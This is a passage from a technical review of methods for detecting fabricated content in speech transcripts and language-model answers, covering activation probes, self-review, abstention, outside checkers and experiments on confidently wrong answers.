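| Medium, cautious | 4.1% | 4.07% | 9.97% |
| Large-v3, original | 47.2% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
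| Large-v3, always on | 0.9% | 10.50% | 11.47% |
| Large-v3, cautious | 4.1% | 2.86% | 1.40% |

The always-on version of large-v3 discarded more than a tenth of the audiobook recordings, which is unacceptable for most purposes. The cautious version is much better, but an external voice activity detector still compares well with it, having cut large-v3's rate of invented text to 5.2% in the same tests without rejecting any of the audiobook speech. It seems safer to have a separate program decide whether anyone is speaking than to rely on Whisper.

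Retraining can cause similar losses. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to the training data. It wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But it also missed more speech. It recovered 41.1% of phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips with deliberately repeated speech.

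Zolkepli then trained large-v3 on silent and noisy clips together with synthetic recordings of phrases Whisper tends to invent, such as "thanks for watching", so that the model would also learn to transcribe them when they were spoken. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without voices, and its accuracy across 58 languages fell. Because the training and test phrases both came from synthetic voices, the improvement on spoken phrases may be smaller with real speakers.

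Whether suppression is worthwhile depends on how much of a recording contains no speech. If 20 of 1,000 segments contain none, then at the average rates in the table, the original large-v3 would invent text for about nine of those 20 and the cautious projection for about one. But the projection would also delete between 14 and 28 segments of real speech, so it would remove more real text than invented text.

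Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest flagging uncertain segments for review instead of deleting them. In this example, a reviewer would have a manageable 33 to 47 segments to check, roughly, of which about 19 would contain no speech. The list might miss segments in which a few real words precede an invented sentence, because the researchers tested the method only on clips that were entirely speech or entirely free of it.

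## Tests of span-level detection in generated text

A short factual answer usually makes one claim, so a detector can give it one score. A long answer may contain dozens of names, dates and figures, most of them correct, and a useful detector must identify the wrong ones. Unlike a transcript, a long answer has no correct version to compare it with, so someone has to decide which stretches of text count as claims and then check each one.

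Repeated sampling also works less well on long answers, because two answers to the same question may cover different facts without contradicting each other. Researchers can restart the model partway through an answer and compare the continuations, but every continuation builds on the text already written. If the model has just invented a scientific paper, all the continuations may name the same journal, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the model is recalling a real paper.

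Probes face a similar difficulty. They score lower when they have to locate each wrong token than when they judge a whole response, according to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), which describes a detector that combines token probabilities with features of the text.

### Training a probe on names, dates and citations

In September 2025, Obeso and colleagues tested probes on long answers. They limited the task to what they call entities: people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity has clear boundaries, and a probe can score it as soon as the model writes it, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

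Obeso and colleagues began with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and added a set ten times larger that covers specialised topics, biographies, research references and landmark court cases. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which gives a model many chances to fabricate. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with access to web search, then extracted the entities from each answer, searched for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as fabricated. Claude occasionally quoted text that the answer did not contain, so they discarded any span that did not match the answer exactly.

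The simplest probe computes a score for each token *i* from the model's internal activations:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here **h**<sub>*i*</sub> is the vector that a layer about 95% of the way through the model produces for the token. The probe learns the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. This linear probe adds almost no computation and leaves the model unchanged.

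The labels apply to whole spans, but often only one or two tokens in a span are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore train the probe on a mixture of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \text{BCE}\Bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\Bigr)$$

The labels *y* are 1 for fabricated text and 0 for everything else. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln *p* when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is 0. The left-hand sum covers all tokens, with a weight *a*<sub>*i*</sub> of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The right-hand sum covers the entities and uses only the highest score in each.

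Suppose the probe gives the three tokens of a fabricated date scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token loss is 2.30 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 4.71, because it penalises both low scores. The span loss is only 0.11, because it counts only the highest score. If the date were correct, the same scores would give a span loss of 2.30, so the probe has to give every token of a correct entity a low score. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the most informative one in each span.

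A stronger version of the probe adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights, to the layers below it. The adapters change the model's activations to make fabricated and sound entities easier to separate, but this also changes what the model writes. With the default settings, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B's answers beat the original model's in only 34.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. Adding a penalty for changes in the output probabilities raised the win rate to 52.8% and the MMLU score to 71.2%, while the probe's AUC on LongFact fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. The version with the penalty is therefore the better choice for a model that flags its own text as it writes.

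### Results on long and short answers

The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model that Obeso and colleagues tested. The recall figures are for a 10% false positive rate. HealthBench consists of medical questions that the researchers kept out of the training data, and TriviaQA of short trivia questions. Each method scores an entity by its most suspect token, except semantic entropy, which gives one score to the whole entity. Perplexity here is one divided by the token probability, so it ranks entities by their lowest token probability.

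| Method | LongFact AUC | LongFact recall | HealthBench AUC | TriviaQA AUC | TriviaQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

On LongFact, the three uncertainty measures missed between 61% and 70% of the fabricated entities. Semantic entropy took far more computation than the other two, because it required ten continuations from the point just before each entity and a second model to compare their meanings. Its AUC was no better than that of plain token probability. One likely reason is that a model can often continue a sentence with several true facts, so its continuations can differ in meaning even when all of them are correct.

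The best probe detected about twice as many fabrications as the uncertainty measures, but at this false positive rate most of its flags would be false alarms when fabrications are rare.

All the methods did better on trivia, partly because Obeso and colleagues removed borderline cases by keeping only questions that the model had answered correctly or wrongly in all five attempts. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy reached an AUC of 0.94 on these questions, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe. Output probabilities may therefore be enough to detect fabrications in short answers from a small model.

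Good results on trivia do not carry over to long text. Probes trained only on trivia had an AUC about 0.10 lower on LongFact than probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia questions did not close the gap. On trivia, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on trivia. Developers who want to flag fabricated spans in long answers therefore need labelled long answers, which cost much more to produce than labelled trivia.

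The probes also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems, although they were trained on entities. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. The test scored each solution by its highest token score, so it does not show whether the probe found the faulty step.

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and tested both on Qwen2.5-7B. They report that, for LongFact answers, the network raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but raised recall at a 10% false positive rate only from 0.69 to 0.70. At the threshold they used, the network had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.57. On a second set of long answers, its recall at that threshold was only 0.08, compared with 0.58 for the linear probe.

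Liang and Wang's results are too unreliable to show that a more complex probe is worth using. Their AUC and accuracy columns agree to four decimal places in every row, which is almost impossible for two different measures, so at least one column is probably wrong. Perplexity and entropy also scored close to or below chance, with AUCs of about 0.30 on trivia, where Obeso and colleagues found 0.81 to 0.94. Liang and Wang scored individual tokens rather than whole entities, which may explain some of the difference, since the later tokens of an invented name often have high probabilities.

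### What the labels miss

Every score in these tests depends on labels from another fallible model. To check the labels, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 factual errors into 100 of the resulting texts. Their annotation system found 729 of the errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it extracted. A human who independently searched the web agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels from the real data.

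The system correctly labelled every planted error it extracted, but it never extracted the other 175. The published recall covers only extracted entities. If the system overlooks the same share of fabrications in ordinary answers, and the best probe catches none of those, the probe's true recall on LongFact would be 58% instead of 72%. That is the worst case, and the probe may well catch many of the overlooked fabrications.

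A true but obscure detail is labelled "Insufficient Information" and counted as fabricated if the search finds no evidence for it, so the probe may partly learn to recognise obscurity. Flags raised for obscurity could still help a reader decide what to check, but they are weaker evidence that something is false.

Using Claude Opus 4 as the annotator on 224 answers raised the AUC by only about 0.01. This suggests that the results do not depend on which of the two models annotated the answers, although models from the same developer may make the same mistakes.

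Some errors contain no false entity to label. For example, "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" includes a real institution and a real year but may be untrue of the person described. The annotation system sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases. Obeso and colleagues list these relational errors as a main limitation, along with faulty reasoning and statements that contradict a document the user supplied.

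*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting generated text that is not supported by the documents supplied to the model. The method uses the model's internal representations to estimate how strongly the documents influenced each token, assuming that they influence supported tokens more. It also tracks influence that arrives through earlier tokens, because a model that has already copied a fact into its answer may no longer draw on the document directly. Finally, it smooths the scores, since unsupported tokens tend to occur in runs. Furumai and colleagues report better detection on two benchmarks with three language models, and each part of the method contributed to the improvement.

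Even short answers can be mislabelled. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, point out that many studies count an answer as fabricated if it differs too much from a short reference answer. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra, founded in 1913" may be counted as fabricated, although the extra detail is true. They collected 900 answers from three small open models and had people judge whether each was factually correct. Two people independently labelled 300 answers, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81.

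No automatic method agreed with the human labels as well as the two human labellers agreed with each other. The methods included word-overlap measures and seven language models acting as judges, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Asking the judges whether text was factually correct, instead of whether the reference answer supported it, usually improved agreement. The same detector's published score can therefore change with the labelling rule.

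### Whether the probe reads self-knowledge

A probe on a model's activations may not rely on private information about whether the model is guessing. Obeso and colleagues trained adapter probes on five models and had each model read and score the others' answers. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe scored its own model's text.

When Llama processes an answer written by Qwen, its activations can reflect only the finished text and what Llama has learned about the subject, not what happened inside Qwen during writing. The small loss of accuracy suggests that most of the signal comes from how Llama processes the text. Probes on larger models also did better on text from every model, which would be expected if broader knowledge helps, but the larger models had more adapter weights too.

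These results do not rule out self-knowledge. Models with similar training tend to learn and miss the same facts, so one model's internal signs of uncertainty could predict another's errors. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a given model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used a different model's activations on the same question.

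Across all questions, probes on a model's own activations generally predicted whether it would answer correctly no better than probes on another model's activations. But on factual questions, any two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so signs that one would fail also predicted that the other would. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact.

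The 5% gap may overstate how much information a model's activations carry about its own success. The two models had opposite results on these questions, so any private signal in the other model's activations would predict the wrong result for the model under test. Part of the gap could come from that misleading signal instead of a better one in the model under test. But both explanations require a private signal, so either one implies that models have some information about their own success on factual questions.

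Most of what a probe detects therefore seems to be available to any model with similar knowledge. A probe on an open model could thus check text from a commercial model whose activations are hidden, although that would no longer be self-flagging. However, if both models share a false belief, both probes could miss it.

### Asking a model to review its own text

Many users can only ask the model whether it made something up. Obeso and colleagues tested this on the two Llama models. After each answer, they quoted one of its sentences and asked the model whether that sentence contained a hallucination. They used only sentences in which the labelled entities were either all supported or all fabricated, with equal numbers of each.

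The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia, but only between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers. The 70B model did considerably better than the 8B model. Self-review worked worse when models were asked about individual entities, the level of detail a reader would want, than when they were asked about sentences.

Obeso and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to answer this question on 10,000 examples from long answers, but performance barely improved. Probes did much better on long text, so the models' activations must contain useful information that is missing from their answers. A different prompt, or training that lets the model reason before it answers, might get more of that information into the answers.

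Research on introspection gives further reason for doubt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence that models have special access to their own states mixed. In one experiment it describes, a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour could. In another, models' judgments about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

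A model may also pass an introspection test without introspecting. In the tests examined in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a linear probe did as well as the model using only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt before the model processes it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models describe themselves consistently, but that the descriptions fit other models about as well. A consistent statement of doubt is therefore not evidence that the model has examined its own state.

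### Stopping or correcting the model

A system can act on a flag before the user sees the text. Obeso and colleagues ran their probes on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped writing and gave a "don't know" response. The table shows correct and wrong answers as shares of all questions, calculated from the published accuracy and attempt rates.

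| Model | Correct, no probe | Correct, with probe | Wrong, no probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2% | 9.6% | 54.9% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 1.1% | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5% | 2.9% | 24.0% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% | 2.1% | 54.4% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.4% | 1.3% | 75.0% | 9.9% |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. About half of the remaining answers were still wrong. If each correct answer earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, the average score would rise from −0.34 to about zero, which the model could also reach by never answering. For the other models, the probe removed between 46% and 71% of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of correct answers too high for practical use.

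Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built a system that prompts Gemma-3-12B to reconsider suspect claims, which is less drastic than stopping the model. One probe finds the spans that make factual claims, and another estimates whether each claim is fabricated. When the second probe flags a claim, the model opens a separate context, where it can keep, retract or correct it. The researchers found that reliable detection required finding claims and judging them in separate steps.

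They also used reinforcement learning to improve the model's retractions and corrections. Additional probes supplied the reward, imitating a web-searching grader at about a ninetieth of its cost. In the best configuration, the model wrote 32 responses to each flag and the system kept the one the probes rated highest. This configuration produced 58% fewer fabrications than the original model.

Only 13 of those 58 percentage points came from fixing the flagged claims. Another 10 came from the trained model fabricating less, and 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which reduced fabrications in the text that followed. The same probes and inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's fabrications by roughly 31%. A flag may therefore be more useful during writing than afterwards, since a correction can prevent later errors that build on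 the first.

### Detectors outside the model

Many span detectors are separate systems that read the finished text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained one to find errors in mathematical reasoning. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, four other models marked the faulty passages, and the researchers gave more weight to marks from the more reliable models. They then trained versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score every token.

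The table gives token-level F1 on solutions that contain errors, measured against labels from GPT-5 and o3. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and AIME 2025 is a competition for strong secondary school students.

| Detector | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 49% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 71% | 76% |
| Trained detector, 0.6 billion parameters | 64% | 64% |
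| Trained detector, 8 billion parameters | 65% | 69% |

On MATH-500, the larger detector wrongly marked 1.3% of the tokens in correct solutions. The smaller one wrongly marked 5.2% on MATH-500 and 10.7% on AIME 2025, so its F1 on faulty solutions overstates how well it would work in practice.

Unlike the entity probes' performance, that of these detectors depended heavily on which model had written the text. On MATH-500, the larger detector's F1 was 65% for solutions by GPT-4o-mini but 41% for solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. For GPT-4o-mini's solutions to two sets of programming problems, it was 49% and 41%. Adding code and Gemini's solutions to the training data raised the programming scores to 74% and 70% but barely changed the score on Gemini's mathematics. Reasoning errors may vary more between models than invented names and dates do.

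Mu-SHROOM, a shared task at the 2025 SemEval workshop, compared many teams' systems on the same texts. Human annotators marked fabricated spans in answers by language models in 14 languages. As *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) explains, a character belonged to the main reference label if more than half the annotators had marked it. The score was intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters marked in both the reference and the prediction divided by the number marked in either:

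$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the annotators mark "2002" and a system marks "born in 2002", the intersection over union (IoU) is 4/12 characters, or 0.33, even though the system's mark would lead a reader to the right place. The annotators often disagreed about which words to mark, which also limits any system's score. A second measure compared each system's confidence with the share of annotators who had marked each character.

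*NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports an average IoU of 0.53. Its best method used one language model to choose search terms, Google to find evidence and GPT-4o to mark the errors, and the team concluded that effective retrieval was essential. The UCSC team also retrieved outside evidence before marking errors. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a system that ranked first in Arabic and Basque, in which one model proposes spans and three others vote on them. None of the three systems relied on signals from the model that wrote the text, so their results are a benchmark for outside checking and don't show that self-flagging works.

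### How far the results apply to current models

Most of these tests used small open models from 2024 and early 2025. Obeso and colleagues tested the five models in the abstention table, only two of which have more than 10 billion parameters. Ashuach and colleagues repeated their main test on the larger Qwen3-32B and found the same overall pattern, but that model is still far from the leading models of late 2026. The most recent models in these studies, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged short answers by other models rather than marking fabrications in their own long answers.

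Outside researchers cannot run probes on the leading closed models because the developers do not release the activations. Researchers could still test prompted self-review on those models. The larger Llama model's better result suggests that current closed models would score above 0.68 on long answers.

Token probabilities detected fabrication less well in the larger of the two Llama models, while the adapter probe did slightly better. On LongFact, the AUC of perplexity was 0.76 for the 8B model and 0.71 for the 70B model, while that of the adapter probe rose from 0.89 to 0.90. On trivia, the AUC of token entropy fell from 0.94 to 0.84, and that of the adapter probe rose from 0.97 to 0.98. If this pattern holds in still larger models, their token probabilities will detect fabrication poorly even where probes work well. However, two models from one family are weak evidence of a trend. Larger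 models may also be harder for probes, since every probe did worse on their text in the cross-model tests.

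## Experiments on fabrications produced with high confidence

A detector can score well on average but do badly on errors that a system makes with near certainty. Speech recognisers make such errors, and Whisper's filters can miss text invented with high confidence. The clearest experiments on these errors, however, use language models that answer factual questions.

### Errors on questions a model can answer

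In February 2025, Simhi and colleagues looked for confident errors. They confirmed that a model could answer a question, changed the surrounding prompt until the model got it wrong, and then measured how certain it was of the wrong answer. In October, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with more natural prompts in *HACK* (2025). Both studies tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google.

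In the October study, the researchers tested whether a model knew an answer by giving it three worked examples and collecting its most probable answer and five random samples for each question. A model counted as knowing the answer if all six matched the reference exactly, and as not knowing it if none did. The researchers set aside the 3% to 5% of questions in between. The models knew about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and about a third of the others.

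The February study used two prompts to induce errors. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. The other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, who need only 50% to pass a test. The October study added 56 realistic prompts, such as a request for a clear, concise and factual answer, as well as prompts that demand accuracy. The question itself stayed the same.

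One question was about the national animal of Greenland. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "polar bear" when asked directly. When the prompt also included an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". Depending on the model and the type of prompt, the models gave wrong answers to about 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions they could otherwise answer correctly, and to 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions.

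The researchers measured certainty using the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy.

### Four kinds of wrong answer

Knowledge and certainty together give four kinds of error. The table illustrates them with the Greenland question. The probabilities are invented.

| | Wrong answer with high certainty | Wrong answer with low certainty |
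|---|---|---|
| The model answers "polar bear" six times out of six when asked directly | Certainty misalignment: "Arctic fox" at 0.90 | Hesitation: "Arctic fox" at 0.40, "polar bear" at 0.35 |
| The model never answers "polar bear" | Uninformed guess: "Arctic fox" at 0.90 | Informed hedging: "Arctic fox" at 0.20, with many rivals |

A threshold on token probability would flag both low-confidence errors in the right column and miss both high-confidence errors in the left, whether or not the model knew the answer. Simhi and colleagues nevertheless concentrate on the top row, where the model knew the answer, because this rules out the simplest explanation for a confident error, that the model has learned a false fact.

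### How many of the errors are confident

The share of errors that count as confident depends on the threshold. Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold *t* that minimises the number of misplaced answers:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \Bigl( \#\{\text{wrong answers with certainty} > t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with certainty} < t\} \Bigr)$$

The experiments used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the test for confident errors stricter. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5, 30% of the wrong answers score above it and 10% of the right ones below, while at 0.7 the figures are 15% and 20%. With 1,000 answers of each kind, the lower threshold misplaces 400 answers and the higher one 350. The formula selects the threshold that misplaces fewer answers, in this case 0.7, so 15% of the errors count as confident. With a more realistic 100 wrong answers and 1,000 right ones, the totals are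 130 and 215, so the formula selects 0.5 and 30% of the errors count as confident.

Even with the stricter threshold, 9% to 43% of the errors made despite knowledge counted as confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. A flag set at this threshold would therefore catch the other 57% to 91%. It would probably do worse in practice, because the researchers needed the right answers to find the best threshold. The table shows the percentages for four of the models, averaged over seven groups of realistic prompts.

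| Model | First-token probability, TriviaQA | First-token probability, Natural Questions | Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 17.6% | 39.6% | 11.2% | 20.0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.4% | 28.7% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 27.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 24.8% | 28.7% | 20.7% | 24.0% |

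Semantic entropy usually gave a lower share of high-confidence fabrications than first-token probability. This may be because the first token covers only part of an answer: a model can assign a high probability to a first name but not to the surname that follows. Instruction tuning roughly doubled Mistral's share on TriviaQA when measured by semantic entropy, but lowered it on Natural Questions when measured by first-token probability. Instruction tuning raises the probabilities of wrong answers, but each model has its own threshold for high confidence, which can offset part of the rise.

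These confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Llama's confident errors on Natural Questions under two different groups of prompts had an average overlap of 26%, measured as the questions in both sets divided by the questions in either, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. Gemma-2 was about as certain of its wrong answers with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion.

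Confident errors on questions a model can answer correctly are nonetheless a small part of all its errors. Of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the base version of Mistral could answer about 646 correctly. With a realistic prompt, it would get about 32 of those wrong, and about 6 of the 32 would have a first-token probability above the threshold. On another 318 questions, all six of its attempts were wrong. If only one in twenty of its answers to these questions came with high certainty, that would add 16 confident errors. Simhi and colleagues left such errors to future work, so the range of 9% to 43% doesn't show what share of a model's total errors a flag would miss.

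### What an average score hides

Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, 200 of them with high confidence. Method A catches 90% of the uncertain errors and 10% of the confident ones, or 740 in total. Method B catches 75% of both kinds, or 750. Their overall recall is almost identical, but B catches 150 confident errors and A only 20.

To expose this difference, Simhi and colleagues score methods on the confident errors alone:

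$$\text{CM-Score} = \frac{|\mathcal{M} \cap \mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{C}|}$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is the set of confident errors that a model makes despite knowing the correct answer, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of errors that a method prevents, for example by withholding the answer. In the strict version, an error belongs to $\mathcal{C}$ only if all three measures rate it as certain, while the looser version requires only one.

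The researchers compared methods based on uncertainty, prompts such as one asking the model to reflect on its answer, and linear probes. Of these, prompts did worst on confident errors. The uncertainty methods were accurate overall but much less effective on confident errors, while the probes did nearly as well on them as on errors in general. The researchers then trained another probe after sharply increasing the share of confident errors in its examples, to 65%. It outperformed existing methods by 1% to 5% on confident errors, but most of the problem remained.

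The comparison is partly circular. The researchers selected errors made with high certainty and then tested methods that look for low certainty, so those methods were bound to do badly. A probe would also have done badly if the researchers had selected errors that it rated as sound. It is more informative that a substantial share of errors passes all the usual uncertainty checks, and that a probe can still detect many of these.

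### What counts as knowing

Six correct answers do not prove that a model firmly knows the answer. The researchers drew the five samples at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the most probable answer. If a model gives "polar bear" a probability of 0.75 and "Arctic fox" 0.25, and each is a single token, the probabilities at this temperature become 0.90 and 0.10. All five samples would then be "polar bear" with a probability of 0.90<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so the model would usually pass the test even though the original probability was only 0.75. A change of prompt could easily change such an answer. That would explain the error, but not the model's high certainty in the wrong answer.

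Besides being worded differently, the later prompts included only one worked example, while the knowledge test included three, so some of the errors may come from having fewer examples.

Simhi and colleagues tested their distinction between errors made despite knowledge and other errors by steering the models. They averaged a model's activations over right answers and over wrong ones, then added a multiple of the difference while the model was answering. This cannot supply missing facts, so it should help only if the model already has the right answer in some form. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of the others. The gap supports the distinction, although most errors remained uncorrected even in the first group.

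Some answers counted as errors may also be correct answers in another form, since the researchers required an exact match with the reference. They checked 40 errors by hand and found one that was essentially right. Correct answers tend to have high certainty, so mislabelled answers could be more common among the confident errors. If 2.5% of all errors were mislabelled and all of these were confident, they would make up more than a quarter of the confident errors where those are 9% of all errors, but only about 6% where they are 43%.

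### Whether induced errors resemble ordinary ones

Ordinary wording is enough to cause these errors. In the October study, human raters judged the realistic prompts to be neutral, but error rates were only somewhat lower than with the Alice and Bob prompt, which all but permits the model to do badly. For Llama on Natural Questions, the rate was 10.6%, compared with 13.9% for Alice and Bob. These results largely answer the objection that the February study's prompts encouraged mistakes.

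Every error in the experiment concerns a question that the same model answers correctly when asked plainly. A system could therefore expose these errors by asking the question again plainly and flagging any disagreement, even if every answer is confident. Repeated sampling with the original prompt would not expose them, because the model may give the same wrong answer each time. If a model has learned a false fact, however, it may repeat the falsehood even when the question is reworded.

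A second model could also help detect errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer. Simhi and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped by only 9% to 16% on questions both models knew. Ashuach and colleagues, by contrast, found that models are usually right and wrong on the same factual questions. The difference makes sense if models share gaps in their knowledge but make mistakes on different facts that they know.

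### Asking a model how confident it is

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested more recent models. It made the questions hard by asking the models to choose between two similar scientists, rather than by rewording questions until the models failed. Each of the 2,925 questions gave a description that broadly fitted both scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one out. For example, one question described a theoretical physicist and foreign member of the Royal Society who never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the choices were Edward Witten (the right answer) and Albert Einstein.

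In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models whether each scientist had received the prize. Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of wrong choices involved pairs for which it had answered both questions correctly. Guessing explains few of these cases, because a model guessing yes or no at random would get both answers wrong as often as both right, and both were wrong in at most 5.5% of any model's errors.

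The models also rated their confidence on a scale up to 100. "Low" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model did before answering.

| Model | Wrong answers | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 72 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 88 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 85 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 93 | 86 |
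| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.5% | 97 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.1% | 99 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 91 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 91 | 81 |

DeepSeek V3.2 Chat's confidence ratings averaged 84.89 when it was right and 84.93 when it was wrong, so on average they were useless for finding errors. The gap between right and wrong answers was only 6 to 7 points for DeepSeek's reasoning model, Gemini with more reasoning, and GPT-5.2 with less reasoning. Gemini with less reasoning had the widest gap, at 21 points. More reasoning widened the gap for Claude but narrowed it for Gemini, whose confidence ratings for wrong answers rose sharply.

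GPT-5.2 again shows that good overall calibration is not enough to flag wrong answers. With less reasoning, its confidence averaged about 90 across all answers, close to its accuracy of 88%. Its confidence in wrong answers still averaged 84, which would give a reader little reason to check them. A guess between two names should be rated 50, but no model's average confidence in its wrong answers was below 62.

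Average ratings leave some uncertainty about how well a threshold would separate right answers from wrong ones. With a 10-point gap between the averages, a threshold could work well if the ratings in each group varied little, but poorly if they varied a lot. Comparisons with Gemini need particular caution, because the researchers used a Gemini model to write the questions.

Hu and colleagues suggest that these errors come from associations that are common in the training text. In their mathematical model, the prompt activates a correct path and a more familiar shortcut, and

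$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\text{training frequency of the shortcut}}{\text{training frequency of the correct path}}$$

up to a factor for how strongly each path favours its own answer. If the shortcut is nine times as frequent and the two answers take up all the probability, the wrong one gets about 0.9. This would explain how a model can be confidently wrong about something it knows. However, the derivation assumes that the prompt does nothing to shift the balance between the paths, which comes close to assuming the result. The researchers could not inspect the training data either. They did test a simple version of the idea, that models prefer the more famous scientist, and it failed: every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one.

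### Whether internal probes do better

A probe could in principle detect an error that does not show in the output probabilities, because the activations may still contain traces of the correct answer or of a conflict between two answers. Simhi and colleagues' results support this for errors that a model makes despite knowing the correct answer. A probe trained on errors from one type of prompt worked nearly as well on errors from the other types, with a loss of less than 5%. The different types of prompt caused errors on different questions, so the probe must have learned something more general than the questions or the wording.

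Probes did much worse on the scientist questions. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The right-hand column covers only questions for which the model had learned both facts.

| Detector | AUC, all questions | AUC, facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three detectors using internal activations | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Weakest of these three | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers | 0.58 | 0.59 |
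| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Outside checker with both scientists' profiles | 0.99 | 0.93 |

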